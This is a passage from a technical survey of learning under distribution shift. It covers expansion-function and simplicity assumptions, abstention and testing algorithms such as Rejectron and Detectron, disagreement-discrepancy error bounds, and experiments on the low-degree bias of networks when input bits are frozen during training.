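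In one example of an unlearnable problem, backgrounds are red for label 0 and blue for label 1 in every training environment, and the colors are swapped in all other environments. The color is perfectly informative and doesn't vary across the training environments, but it varies as much as possible over all environments. No expansion function s allows this, because s(0) = 0.

The theorem still relies on the test distribution of the classifier's features being close to the training distribution. A learner would need test data to verify this, and the expansion function replaces that data. It isn't a useful substitute when there is only one training environment, because the variation of every feature is then 0 and the assumption becomes that no informative feature ever changes its distribution for a given label.

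Ye and colleagues looked for an expansion function in Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They trained thousands of networks to get about two million features, then compared each feature's variation in the training styles with its variation in all four. With δ = 0, no expansion function was possible, because some uninformative features barely varied in training but varied a lot elsewhere. With δ of at least 0.15, they could draw one. That is encouraging, but an increasing curve can be drawn above any finite set of points unless some feature varies elsewhere and hardly at all in training. They also needed labeled pictures in the unseen style, which a learner wouldn't have.

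The idea has a practical use even when s is unknown. Ye and colleagues trained 200 networks for each of 12 choices of unseen environment and picked the one with the highest score, defined as accuracy on held-out training data minus a penalty for variation. Compared with choosing by accuracy alone, this raised average accuracy in the unseen environment from 84.9% to 86.6% on one benchmark, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on a third. Accuracy rose in nine of the 12 cases, stayed the same in two and fell slightly in one.

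### Assuming that the true rule is the simplest

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, propose the more general assumption that the true rule is the simplest of all the rules that fit the training distribution equally well. They measure simplicity with a function R of the model's parameters, such as the sum of the squared parameters. The learner minimizes the average training loss plus a multiple of R.

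The idea came from an experiment in which Ge and colleagues trained an image generator on 200,000 small pictures of circles that varied in background, color and size, with two options for each. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations: one combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. The generator still produced good pictures of the other four. An additive rule could have done this too, since it has a base value and one effect for each attribute, and four combinations are enough to determine these.

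In a simpler version of the task, a small network trained on data near the same four combinations learned to return three input numbers unchanged, and it also did so near the other four. Ge and colleagues then trained more networks to behave correctly on the first four combinations and wrongly on the rest, and these consistently had a larger sum of squared parameters. The right rule was therefore the simplest by this measure. But returning the input unchanged is an especially simple rule, so this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

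Their first theorem assumes a gap, meaning that every other parameter setting that fits equally well has an R at least Δ above that of the true one. For example, suppose the true rule is sin(βx) with β = 1 and the training inputs are all whole numbers. Then β = 1 − 2π fits perfectly as well, but at x = 0.5 it gives −0.48 instead of 0.48. If R is β², the true rule has an R of 1 and this rival has about 27.9, so Δ is about 26.9. (The theorem also rules out good fits at arbitrarily large parameters, which here means limiting the range of β.) With n examples, the excess loss at test is at most a constant times

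(log n / n) · (T + S/Δ²).

T reflects the covariate shift and equals the number of parameters when there is no shift. S depends on how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters away from their true values. Halving the gap multiplies the second term by four. The theorem also assumes that the training loss curves upward in every direction around each parameter setting that fits, and that any local minimum that fits less well is worse by a fixed amount. The learner must find the exact minimum, using a penalty whose size depends on Δ.

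Often there is no gap. Suppose the taxi fare may include a night surcharge of c dollars, and every training trip took place by day. Then every value of c fits the data, however close to 0. Ge and colleagues' second theorem is meant for such continuous families, but none can satisfy its conditions. The theorem requires any parameter setting that is nearly as simple as the true one to be extremely close to it. If R is higher by Δ, the distance can be at most Δ^τ, where τ is at least 9. A rule one billionth away from the true one would therefore need an R at least 0.1 higher. At smaller distances R would have to rise even more steeply, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that R is smooth. As stated, the second theorem therefore covers no case that the first one doesn't.

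The method itself can still work in such cases. With a penalty on c², the taxi learner sets the surcharge to 0, which is correct if nights cost the same as days. If nights cost more, it underestimates every night fare. We can't tell which is true from the daytime trips, or from the size of the gap in R, which compares the rules with each other and not with the fares. The answer can also depend on how the rules are described, as with Goodman's "grue". If the learner's second parameter is the surcharge minus $3, the same penalty favors a surcharge of $3.

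## Using unlabeled test data to detect missing overlap

A user with a classifier h and a batch of unlabeled test inputs can train a second classifier, a domain classifier, to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. If it does better than chance on fresh inputs, the distributions differ. This is a poor way to predict whether h will fail, because the distributions may differ only in features that h ignores. When every test photo has a yellow corner pixel and no training photo does, a domain classifier can be right 100% of the time, even though a cat detector that ignores the pixel is as accurate as before. The same happens whenever the input includes its date. On an equal mix of training and test inputs, the best possible domain classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions on the whole input.

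Restricting the domain classifier to the features that h uses doesn't help, because it then ignores the features that the true rule f uses. For example, h might classify by the scene, with equal numbers of indoor dogs and outdoor cats in the training data and equal numbers of outdoor dogs and indoor cats in the test data. The restricted classifier finds no difference, because half the images are indoors in both sets.

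A better method uses the training labels, which limit what f can be. It searches the learner's class for a classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Suppose h fits the training labels and the class contains f. If h were wrong on many test inputs, f would be such a classifier, so if a complete search finds none, h has low error on the test inputs.

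### Abstaining where a rival disagrees

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into Rejectron, an algorithm that may abstain on some inputs. It takes m labeled training examples and m unlabeled test inputs, and works as follows.

1. Choose a rule h from the class with the fewest errors on the training examples.
2. Find the rule c in the class with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that the algorithm has not yet rejected and on which c and h disagree, minus m + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
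3. If the score is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every possible input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Because of the large weight in step 2, one disagreement on the training data lowers a rival's score by more than disagreement on every test input could raise it. If the class contains f, every rival that the algorithm uses therefore fits all the training examples. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that h misclassifies without abstaining make up at most a share ε of the test inputs, because otherwise f would have scored above ε. The rejected regions contain none of the m training inputs, so they probably have low probability under the training distribution, by an argument like that of Blumer and colleagues.

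For a class of VC dimension d that contains f, let

ε\* = √( 8d ln(2m)/m ) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

With ε set to ε\*, the algorithm abstains on at most a share ε\* of the training distribution and mislabels at most a share 2ε\* of the test distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any test distribution. For the medium-build rectangles, ε\* = 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 37,000 labeled examples and as many test inputs, compared with 2,248 examples from the general formula for when the training and test distributions are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some of this increase is unavoidable, because for some classes the sum of the two shares can't fall faster than √(d/m).

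The guarantee doesn't limit how often the algorithm abstains on test data, and sometimes it should abstain on everything. But it rarely abstains where there is overlap. If no input is more than five times as likely in the test distribution as in training, and the algorithm abstains on 2% of the training distribution, it abstains on at most 10% of the test distribution.

In the pixel example, let h = x, where x is the animal and y the corner pixel. If the class also contains x XOR y, that rule agrees with h on every training photo and disagrees on every photo with a yellow pixel, so Rejectron abstains on all the yellow-pixel photos. Suppose instead that the class contains only one-feature rules, and that no feature other than x matches the label on every training photo. Then no other rule in the class agrees with h throughout training, and Rejectron abstains on none of the yellow-pixel photos.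 A direct check of overlap on every set of features that f might use would still fail here, because the pixel is the same in every training photo. Rejectron does better because a rule based only on the pixel gets many training photos wrong, so it cannot be f.

If all the training dogs are indoors and all the training cats are outdoors, a rule based on the scene fits the training data as well as a rule based on the animal, even in the one-feature class. Rejectron then abstains on outdoor dogs and indoor cats, where the two rules disagree, and labels the other photos.

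These results depend on the choice of the class of rules. If the true rule is x XOR y and the class contains only one-feature rules, Rejectron accepts and misclassifies every yellow-pixel photo, and unlabeled photos can't reveal this mistake.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a variant, URejectron, that doesn't use labels. It looks for any two rules in the class that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In the one-feature class, "the pixel is yellow" and "always 0" are such a pair, so URejectron rejects every yellow-pixel photo. The same pair made the discrepancy equal to 1.

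Noise makes abstention less effective. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the test error and the rejection rate on the training distribution are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lowercase letters. Half of one test set consisted of capitals, and half of another consisted of thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misclassified. They used the simplest form of URejectron, a domain classifier with an adjustable threshold. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few training letters and left few errors. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error of only 0.8% on the test set with capitals but failed on the repeated mistakes. This is good evidence that unlabeled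 test inputs help. But the experiments don't test the search for rivals, and neither test set had a large harmless difference, like the yellow pixel, that could mislead a domain classifier.

Searching for a rival is also computationally hard. The algorithm makes m + 1 copies of each training example, adds the remaining test inputs with the opposite of h's labels, and looks for the rule with the fewest errors on this artificial data set. No fast method exists for finding such a rule in general, even for half-spaces.

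### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for guarantees that a computer can provide in reasonable time. Their learner sees labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, and either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. In the noise-free case, it must meet two conditions with high probability:

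- If it accepts, the classifier has test error of at most ε.
- If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The algorithm may reject any other test set, even one the classifier would have labeled perfectly. The efficient algorithms assume nothing about the test distribution, but they do assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or the uniform distribution on binary features. In these distributions, no feature is constant and no two features are identical. That excludes the pixel example and leaves cases where something rare in training becomes common in the test data.

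One of their methods computes the average of every product of up to k features on the test inputs, and rejects if any of these averages is far from its value in training. With 100 features and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million products. The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials of low degree whose mean squared gap is small in training. The squared gap is a polynomial too, so if the averages match, its mean is also small on the test inputs. A polynomial that fits the training labels well then fits the test labels too. But as an alarm, the method has the same fault as a domain classifier, because a change in the average of one irrelevant feature is enough to make it reject.

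Another method uses the learned rule. If the rule is a half-space through the origin and the learner knows its direction accurately, only the labels of inputs near the boundary are uncertain. The method rejects the test data if too many inputs lie there.

With n features, half-spaces through the origin take polynomial time. For general half-spaces and normally distributed training inputs, the time is n^(O(log 1/ε)) without label noise and about n^(1/ε²) with it. Some classes are much harder to test than to learn. For convex sets, ordinary learning takes about 2^(√n) time, but any learner that meets the two conditions needs 2^(Ω(n)). With 100 features, ignoring constants, these times are 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰.

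Later work makes the tests more tolerant of small shifts. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that comparing averages can reject a test set whose total variation distance from training is far below ε, even though such a small shift could hardly change the error. Their testers accept whenever the distance is at most a constant times ε. The paper also gives the first efficient algorithms that abstain on individual inputs for several classes of classifiers, including half-spaces. These algorithms look for a polynomial whose mean square is much larger on the test data than on the training data, and abstain on the inputs that make it large.

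In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing overlap only on the relevant features. They assume that f is a convex set that depends on only k directions, and that the training inputs are normally distributed. The learner first estimates these directions from labeled data. It then divides the space they span into a grid of cells and checks that no cell contains unreasonably many test inputs. It also checks that few test inputs lie very far out, where a small error in the estimated directions would matter.

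One version must accept every test distribution that isn't too concentrated or too spread out, even if it has several peaks and is very different from the training distribution. That covers many harmless shifts, but the limits apply in every direction, including irrelevant ones, so a test set in which some irrelevant feature is constant may be rejected. For intersections of k half-spaces, the test only needs to count how many test inputs lie near the learned boundary or very far out. Counting them takes polynomial time, but training takes time exponential in k⁵/ε.

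The assumptions about the training distribution are necessary for speed. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without them, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as abstaining on single inputs. A tester that rejects has distinguished the test sample from the training sample, and their proof turns this into a rule that guesses, slightly better than chance, which distribution a single input came from. Combining many such rules divides the inputs into regions, and the learner abstains only in regions where nearly all inputs come from the test distribution. It follows that even half-spaces are hard to test for arbitrary training distributions, unless there is a fast way to learn all rules that are "an OR of ANDs", which researchers have sought for decades. For half-spaces, the difficulty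 disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time for learning with abstention from about n^(√s) to n^(O(log² s)) for ORs of s ANDs on uniform binary inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient testers for neural networks, including a polynomial-time algorithm for some networks with one hidden layer.

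With noisy labels, the guarantees again depend on λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no tester can avoid this. When the tester accepts, the usual guarantee is a test error of at most λ + opt + ε, the bound in Theorem 9 of Aaronson and colleagues with r = 1. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes opt from the bound. Its learner looks for a classifier h that, for every rule g in the class, disagrees with g on the test inputs at most about as often as g is wrong in training. Since some g achieves λ, the test error of h is at most about λ. In the earlier example with a random 10% of labels wrong, the bound falls from 30% to 20%. But a user without test labels still can't generally estimate λ.

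### Tests for neural networks

For deep networks, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give up the complete search and train a single rival, which they call a critic. The disagreement discrepancy of h and a critic c is

Δ(h, c) = disagreement at test − disagreement in training.

The test error of h equals its training error plus Δ(h, f), by definition. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of f, then

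test error of h ≤ training error of h + Δ(h, c),

plus a term for sampling error. That term alone is about 18 percentage points for a test set of 68 images at 99% confidence, even with unlimited training data.

The critic is a linear rule whose input is either the network's learned features or its logits, the final scores it computes for each class. The bound assumes that at least one such critic makes h look as bad as the true labels do, or worse. Consider again the score s that is positive for dogs and the frozen pixel y, and let h be the rule "s > 0". A critic that takes both s and y as input can use "s + cy > 0" with a large c, which agrees with h in training but labels every test photo a dog. If half the test photos show cats, the bound is at least 50%. A critic that takes only s as input can't use the pixel, so the bound stays near the training error. This tighter bound is correct only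 if the pixel doesn't affect the label.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image data sets with many kinds of shift. They compared it with estimates of test error based on the network's confidence. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true error, in percentage points, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted. The table separates ordinary training methods from domain-adversarial ones such as the DANN.

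| Prediction | Gap, ordinary | Held, ordinary | Gap, adversarial | Held, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |

The confidence-based estimate is closer on average but usually too optimistic. The critic's prediction is looser but nearly always holds for ordinary networks, which is strong evidence that the assumption is reasonable for shifts like these. As Rosenfeld and Garg expected, the prediction fails more often for domain-adversarial networks, because training these networks suppresses the differences between training and test inputs that a critic needs.

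*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Rejectron into a test called the Detectron, for cases where a user only wants to know whether to stop using a model. Rejectron repeats the training examples, which would turn 10,000 of them into about 100 million. The Detectron instead gives each of q test inputs a weight of 1/(q + 1), so that disagreement on all of them together counts for less than one training example. It trains several networks in turn to match the training labels and disagree with h on the test inputs. Each network concentrates on the test inputs where the earlier networks still agreed with h.

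A flexible network can disagree with h on a few inputs even when the distribution hasn't shifted. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on fresh inputs from the training distribution, and raise an alarm only if disagreement is significantly higher on the test inputs. On image and tabular data, the Detectron detected shifts better than existing methods, especially with test sets as small as ten inputs. An alarm doesn't prove that h is making mistakes. For example, networks that can represent x XOR y might disagree with h on every yellow-pixel photo, even if h ignores the pixel.

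Failing to find a rival is also weaker evidence in practice than in theory, because training may miss a rival that exists. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines this problem for the loss functions used to train critics. If training underestimates the largest discrepancy, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound looks tighter but may not hold. The paper compares loss functions for error bounds and shift detection, and extends Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments to test data chosen by an adversary.

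### Changes in the labeling rule

No method that sees only unlabeled test inputs can detect a change in the labeling rule. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, which goes out of date if the law changes. In the extreme case, the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs but every label is reversed, so a classifier that was perfect in training is wrong on every test input. A domain classifier can still do no better than chance, and a search for rivals finds no more disagreement than it would on fresh training inputs. A tester that meets Klivans and colleagues' second condition must accept.

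Finding out how often labeling rules change requires labeled data from the places where people use classifiers. Checking a particular classifier may take only a few labels. If it is wrong on 10% of test inputs, labeling 29 of them chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

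## Experiments that hold one feature fixed during training

When a feature is held fixed in training, many rules fit the data equally well, and how the classifier behaves at test depends on which rule the training procedure selects. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) tested this by holding one input bit constant during training and letting it vary at test. All the other bits were uniformly random in both, so the two distributions differed only in that bit.

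Let A be the set of features that the true rule f or the learned rule h uses. If A excludes the frozen bit, overlap on A is perfect. If A includes it, half of the test inputs have a value of that bit that never occurred in training.

### Influence and the Fourier–Walsh expansion

In these experiments, each bit is +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so the XOR of two bits is their product. In the pixel example, where y = 1 for a red pixel, the correct rule is x and the reversed rule is xy.

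You can write every function of such bits, in exactly one way, as a weighted sum of products of different bits. This sum is the function's Fourier–Walsh expansion. For example, the majority vote of three people is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

If two people vote +1 and one votes −1, the votes add up to 1 and their product is −1, so the formula gives ½(1 + 1) = 1. The degree of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, which is 3 here.

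The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the function's value when all the bits are random. One person's vote changes the majority only if the other two disagree, so each vote has an influence of ½. For functions that return +1 or −1, the influence is also the sum of the squared coefficients of the products that contain the bit. The products that contain x₁ are x₁ and x₁x₂x₃, so its influence is (½)² + (½)² = ½.

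A network that fits the training data perfectly and ignores the frozen bit labels every test input as if the bit still had its training value. The bit has changed in half of the test inputs, and the network is wrong on those where the change affects the label. The share of test inputs it gets wrong is therefore half the bit's influence. Abbe and colleagues measure error as half the mean squared difference between the output and the label. Each wrong label counts as 2, so the network's error equals the influence.

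### A four-bit example

In their example, the label is x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. The expansion is

f = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

Suppose x₂ is 1 throughout training. Then x₂x₃ always equals x₃, and x₁x₂x₃ always equals x₁x₃, so the data can't separate them. The low-degree solution uses the shorter product each time:

½x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

Its error is the influence of x₂, which is (½)² + (½)² = ½.

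The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. It splits each coefficient equally between the product without x₂ and the product with it, so ½x₃, for example, becomes ¼x₃ + ¼x₂x₃. Its error is only ¼, lower than the low-degree solution's, because the two halves cancel on every input with x₂ = −1 and the output is 0, midway between the two labels. The low-degree solution labels half of these inputs correctly, and guessing a label whenever the minimum-norm solution outputs 0 would do equally well on average.

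The halves cancel in the same way for any rule with labels of +1 and −1. The minimum-norm solution therefore has an error of ¼ whichever bit is frozen, even if that bit has no effect on the label. The error of the low-degree solution ranges from 0 for an irrelevant bit to 1 for a bit that always changes the label. In the pixel example, the low-degree solution is x, which classifies every photo correctly, while the minimum-norm solution is ½(x + xy), which returns 0 for every photo with a yellow pixel.

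A bias toward low degree thus has the same effect on frozen features as choosing the sparsest rule that fits. Freezing a relevant feature adds error equal to that feature's influence. An irrelevant feature can be frozen without adding error, because h doesn't depend on it and A doesn't contain it.

### How closely networks followed the prediction

Abbe and colleagues trained networks on pointer value retrieval, a family of tasks in which the first few bits of the input point to a later position. The label is a function, such as the majority, of a short window of bits starting at that position. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a Transformer and an MLP-Mixer. In an MLP, each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses attention to combine information from different positions. An MLP-Mixer uses small MLPs to do this instead.

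With inputs of 11 bits, the researchers froze each bit after the pointer in turn and trained each network 40 times. The test error of the MLP and the Transformer was close to the frozen bit's influence in every case. The MLP-Mixer's error rose and fell with the influence but was higher. The pattern was similar with 20 bits, of which four were the pointer:

| Label computed from the window | Influence of the frozen bit | MLP error | Transformer error | MLP-Mixer error |
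|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 4 bits | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |
| Minimum of 2 bits | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Product of 3 bits | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |

The influences depend only on the tasks. Each bit belongs to three of the 16 three-bit windows. Flipping it always changes the product of a window that contains it, so its influence is 3/16 for the product. Flipping it changes the majority half the time, so its influence there is 3/32. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so its close match to the results for two very different architectures is good evidence of a low-degree bias on these tasks.

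The researchers also tracked the coefficients during training. The MLP and the Transformer learned the shorter products first, which left little error for the longer ones to correct. The MLP-Mixer, with x₆ frozen, gave equal weight to x₆ and the constant term, much like the minimum-norm solution.

All the frozen bits in these tasks were relevant, but the results also apply to irrelevant ones. When a bit is frozen, the training data are the same as if the true rule ignored that bit. The networks that scored badly because they ignored a relevant bit would therefore have scored almost perfectly if the bit had been irrelevant.

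The bias doesn't arise in every model. In linear regression, the frozen bit is always 1, so its weight gets the same updates as the constant term, and each ends up with half of the total. If the true value is always 1, the model learns ½ + ½x_k and returns 0 when the bit flips. Abbe and colleagues found that adding layers, or starting from smaller weights, moved the error toward the influence. When the initial weights are small, the constant in the last layer changes much faster than anything in the earlier layers, so it accounts for almost the whole total before the frozen bit's weight has grown. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this for fully connected linear networks with two layers, under a condition on the initial weights, and for diagonal linear networks, which treat each input separately, with two or more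 layers.

### Combinations that never occur in training

The 2024 paper also considers cases where every bit varies but some combinations are missing. Suppose three people vote, and in training the first two never both vote −1. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always 0, so x₁x₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. A learner can use this to replace the product x₁x₂x₃ in the majority by x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃, which gives

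½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

This function has degree 2 and agrees with the majority on all the training data. When the first two people both vote −1, it equals 2x₃ − 1, which has the correct sign (−3) if the third person also votes −1 but the wrong sign (+1) if the third votes +1. Both rules use all three votes, so a preference for sparse rules doesn't favor either one.

Abbe and colleagues call this function the min-degree interpolator. Among all functions that fit the training data, it has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the longest products. Ties are broken by comparing the same sum for the next longest products, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function.

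Under certain conditions, random features models provably learn a solution that avoids long products of bits whenever shorter ones fit the training data. A random features model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second layer. The true rule must depend on a fixed number of bits while the total number of bits, d, grows, and the response function of the units must satisfy a technical condition. A product of k bits has a typical squared coefficient of about 1/dᵏ in each random feature, so the second layer needs a squared weight of about dᵏ to produce it. With 100 bits, a product of two bits needs roughly 100 times the squared weight of a single bit. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so it favors shorter products.

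The evidence for Transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer on every 15-bit input that the restriction allowed. When the target was x₀x₁ and the pair (−1, −1) never occurred, the network learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator, x₀ + x₁ − 1. When the target was the majority of three bits in a 40-bit input, it again learned the min-degree interpolator, apart from a small remainder of the target's product term. MLPs kept a larger remainder.

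Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these tasks in *Making Transformers Logical*. For the product of two bits, their standard Transformer labeled all the seen inputs correctly but none of the unseen ones. The min-degree interpolator, x₀ + x₁ − 1, also gets the unseen inputs wrong, because it equals −3 at (−1, −1), where the true label is +1. For the majority, the Transformer was right on about 60% of unseen inputs, with large differences between runs, while the min-degree interpolator would be right on 50%.

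The same bias may help explain why networks that learn a task on short inputs often fail on longer ones. Suppose the target is the product of ten bits, and no training input contains more than three −1s. A function of degree 3 then fits the training data perfectly. Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound on its test error that puts the mean squared error here above 7,000, whereas always returning 0 would give an error of 1.

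### Where the bias weakens

Abbe and colleagues report several exceptions. A Transformer almost recovered the true rule when its input consisted only of the four bits in the target product, with one of them frozen, but adding a few irrelevant bits was enough to restore the low-degree solution. Random features models built from rectified linear units don't favor products of three bits over products of four, so with x₀ frozen they give equal weight to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. In MLPs, higher learning rates weaken the bias toward low-degree solutions.

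Another exception is the causal mask, which most language models use and which lets each position draw information only from earlier ones. The researchers trained Transformers with this mask on products of two bits in an input of 16, with one of the two frozen. If the frozen bit is xᵢ, the learned rule has the form

(1 − α)xⱼ + αxᵢxⱼ,

where α is 0 for the low-degree solution and 1 for the true rule. Without separate information about positions, α was 0.55 when the frozen bit was the first in the input and 0.47 when it was the last. In the other six arrangements it was at most 0.15. With information about positions, it never exceeded 0.17.

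When xᵢ flips to −1, this rule returns (1 − 2α)xⱼ. The true label is −xⱼ, so the sign is right only if α is above ½. If the true rule were xⱼ alone, the sign would be right only if α were below ½. The network with α = 0.55 therefore gets the sign right, by a small margin, only if the true label depends on the frozen bit. A weaker low-degree bias thus helps only where frozen features tend to be relevant.

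A user who knows something about the true rule can build it into the training. Abbe and colleagues used a target that stays the same when all the bits move one place in a circle. They added a penalty for changing the output when the bits are shuffled, and the Transformer's error on unseen inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95. Ma and colleagues added an adjustable mask to the attention, with starting values that encouraged interactions between the bits they knew to be relevant. Accuracy on unseen inputs rose from 0% to 100% for the product of two bits and from 60% to 100% for the majority. Encoding the same pattern in the network's ordinary initial weights left accuracy on the product at 0%, because training erased the pattern.

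### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, show that the bias is less reliable when features can take more than two values. Suppose the true value is always 1, and a feature x₁ is always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1. But if the other features take at least three values each, a random features model whose units return (1 + z)² learns a rule that approaches

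3/5 + (2/5)x₁

as the model and the number of features grow. With binary features, the damage from using x₁ would be limited, because x₁ could only change to −1. Here it could also change to −4, where the rule returns −1. With the S-shaped sigmoid response function, the model learned to ignore x₁ almost completely.

They also prove that random features models do reach the lowest possible degree if the random weights are small enough and the response function is a suitable polynomial. But the lowest degree no longer guarantees that the rule ignores a frozen feature. When the target was x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ was always 1, the learned rule used x₁. Products such as x₁x₂ have degree 2, the same as the target, so including them doesn't raise the rule's degree.

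Transformers gave mixed results. With 15 features that took whole-number values from −2 to 2, a constant target and one frozen feature, the Transformer learned the constant and ignored the frozen feature. In another task, the features were −1, 0 or 1, the target was x₁x₂, and at least one of these two was always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The Transformer instead converged to a function very close to

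½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. This formula looks complicated, but for these values it simply returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂. A rule can therefore have a high degree as a polynomial and still be simple in other terms, perhaps including those that matter for a Transformer. At a lower learning rate, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, but the network did not appear to be approaching the min-degree interpolator.

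### A Transformer that used the frozen bits

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found a case where the bias fails even for binary inputs. The target was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples were all 1s, and the other half had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 positions, so the last five bits were always 1. At test, the single 0 was always among those last five.

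The min-degree interpolator ignores the last five bits, so it would return 1 for every test input and be right half the time. A small two-layer Transformer classified all of them correctly, having learned to use bits that never varied in training.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with RASP-L, a programming language whose basic operations are easy for a Transformer to carry out. They conjecture that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. One line of RASP-L computes the AND of all the bits by searching the input for a 0. Restricting the search to the first 15 positions would take extra code. They add that the result doesn't hold for MLPs. This is Goodman's point about vocabulary again, because the simplest rule in RASP-L isn't the one with the fewest features or the lowest degree.

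Abbe and colleagues (2024) reply that this is a boundary case, because every input bit is relevant. Their experiments support this, since a few irrelevant bits were enough to restore the low-degree bias. However, those experiments used products of bits, not ANDs. The Transformer in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also had a causal mask, and there were only 16 different training inputs, so far more rules fit the training data than in the other experiments.

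The 100% score also depends on the choice of target. If the true rule had been the AND of the first 15 bits, the training data would have been identical, but the same network would have been wrong on half of the test inputs. The theorems of Aaronson and colleagues don't guarantee that h carries over in this experiment, because A contains the five frozen bits, on which there is no overlap. It carries over because h happens to equal f.

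### Sparsity, degree and sensitivity

Aaronson and colleagues use sparsity as a formal version of Occam's razor, but training doesn't always produce the sparsest rule that fits the data. In the AND experiment, the sparsest rule that fits uses 15 bits, and the Transformer used 20.

Preferring low-degree rules and preferring sparse rules lead to the same choice when a bit is frozen, but they can lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose that x₁x₂ equals x₃ + x₄ + x₅ on every training input. The product uses two features and has degree 2, while the sum uses three features and has degree 1. A learner that prefers sparse rules would choose the product, and one that prefers low-degree rules would choose the sum. If the learner chooses the sum and the product is the true rule, A contains five features instead of two, which makes overlap harder.

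*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves that Transformers can generalize well on functions whose Fourier–Walsh expansion has few terms, mostly of low degree. Such functions also depend on fairly few input bits. For example, ten products of at most three bits involve at most 30 bits. The proof assumes an idealized learner that finds solutions of low sharpness, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the error.

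A third description, low sensitivity, fits more of the Transformer results. A rule's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the label if flipped on its own, and its average over all inputs is the sum of the bits' influences. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that Transformers with random weights are biased toward low sensitivity, and reports that the bias persists after training. In the pixel example, the correct rule has an average sensitivity of 1 and the reversed rule has 2. In the voting example, the true majority has 1.5 and the sign of the min-degree interpolator has 1.25. In both examples, low sensitivity therefore predicts the same choice as low degree.

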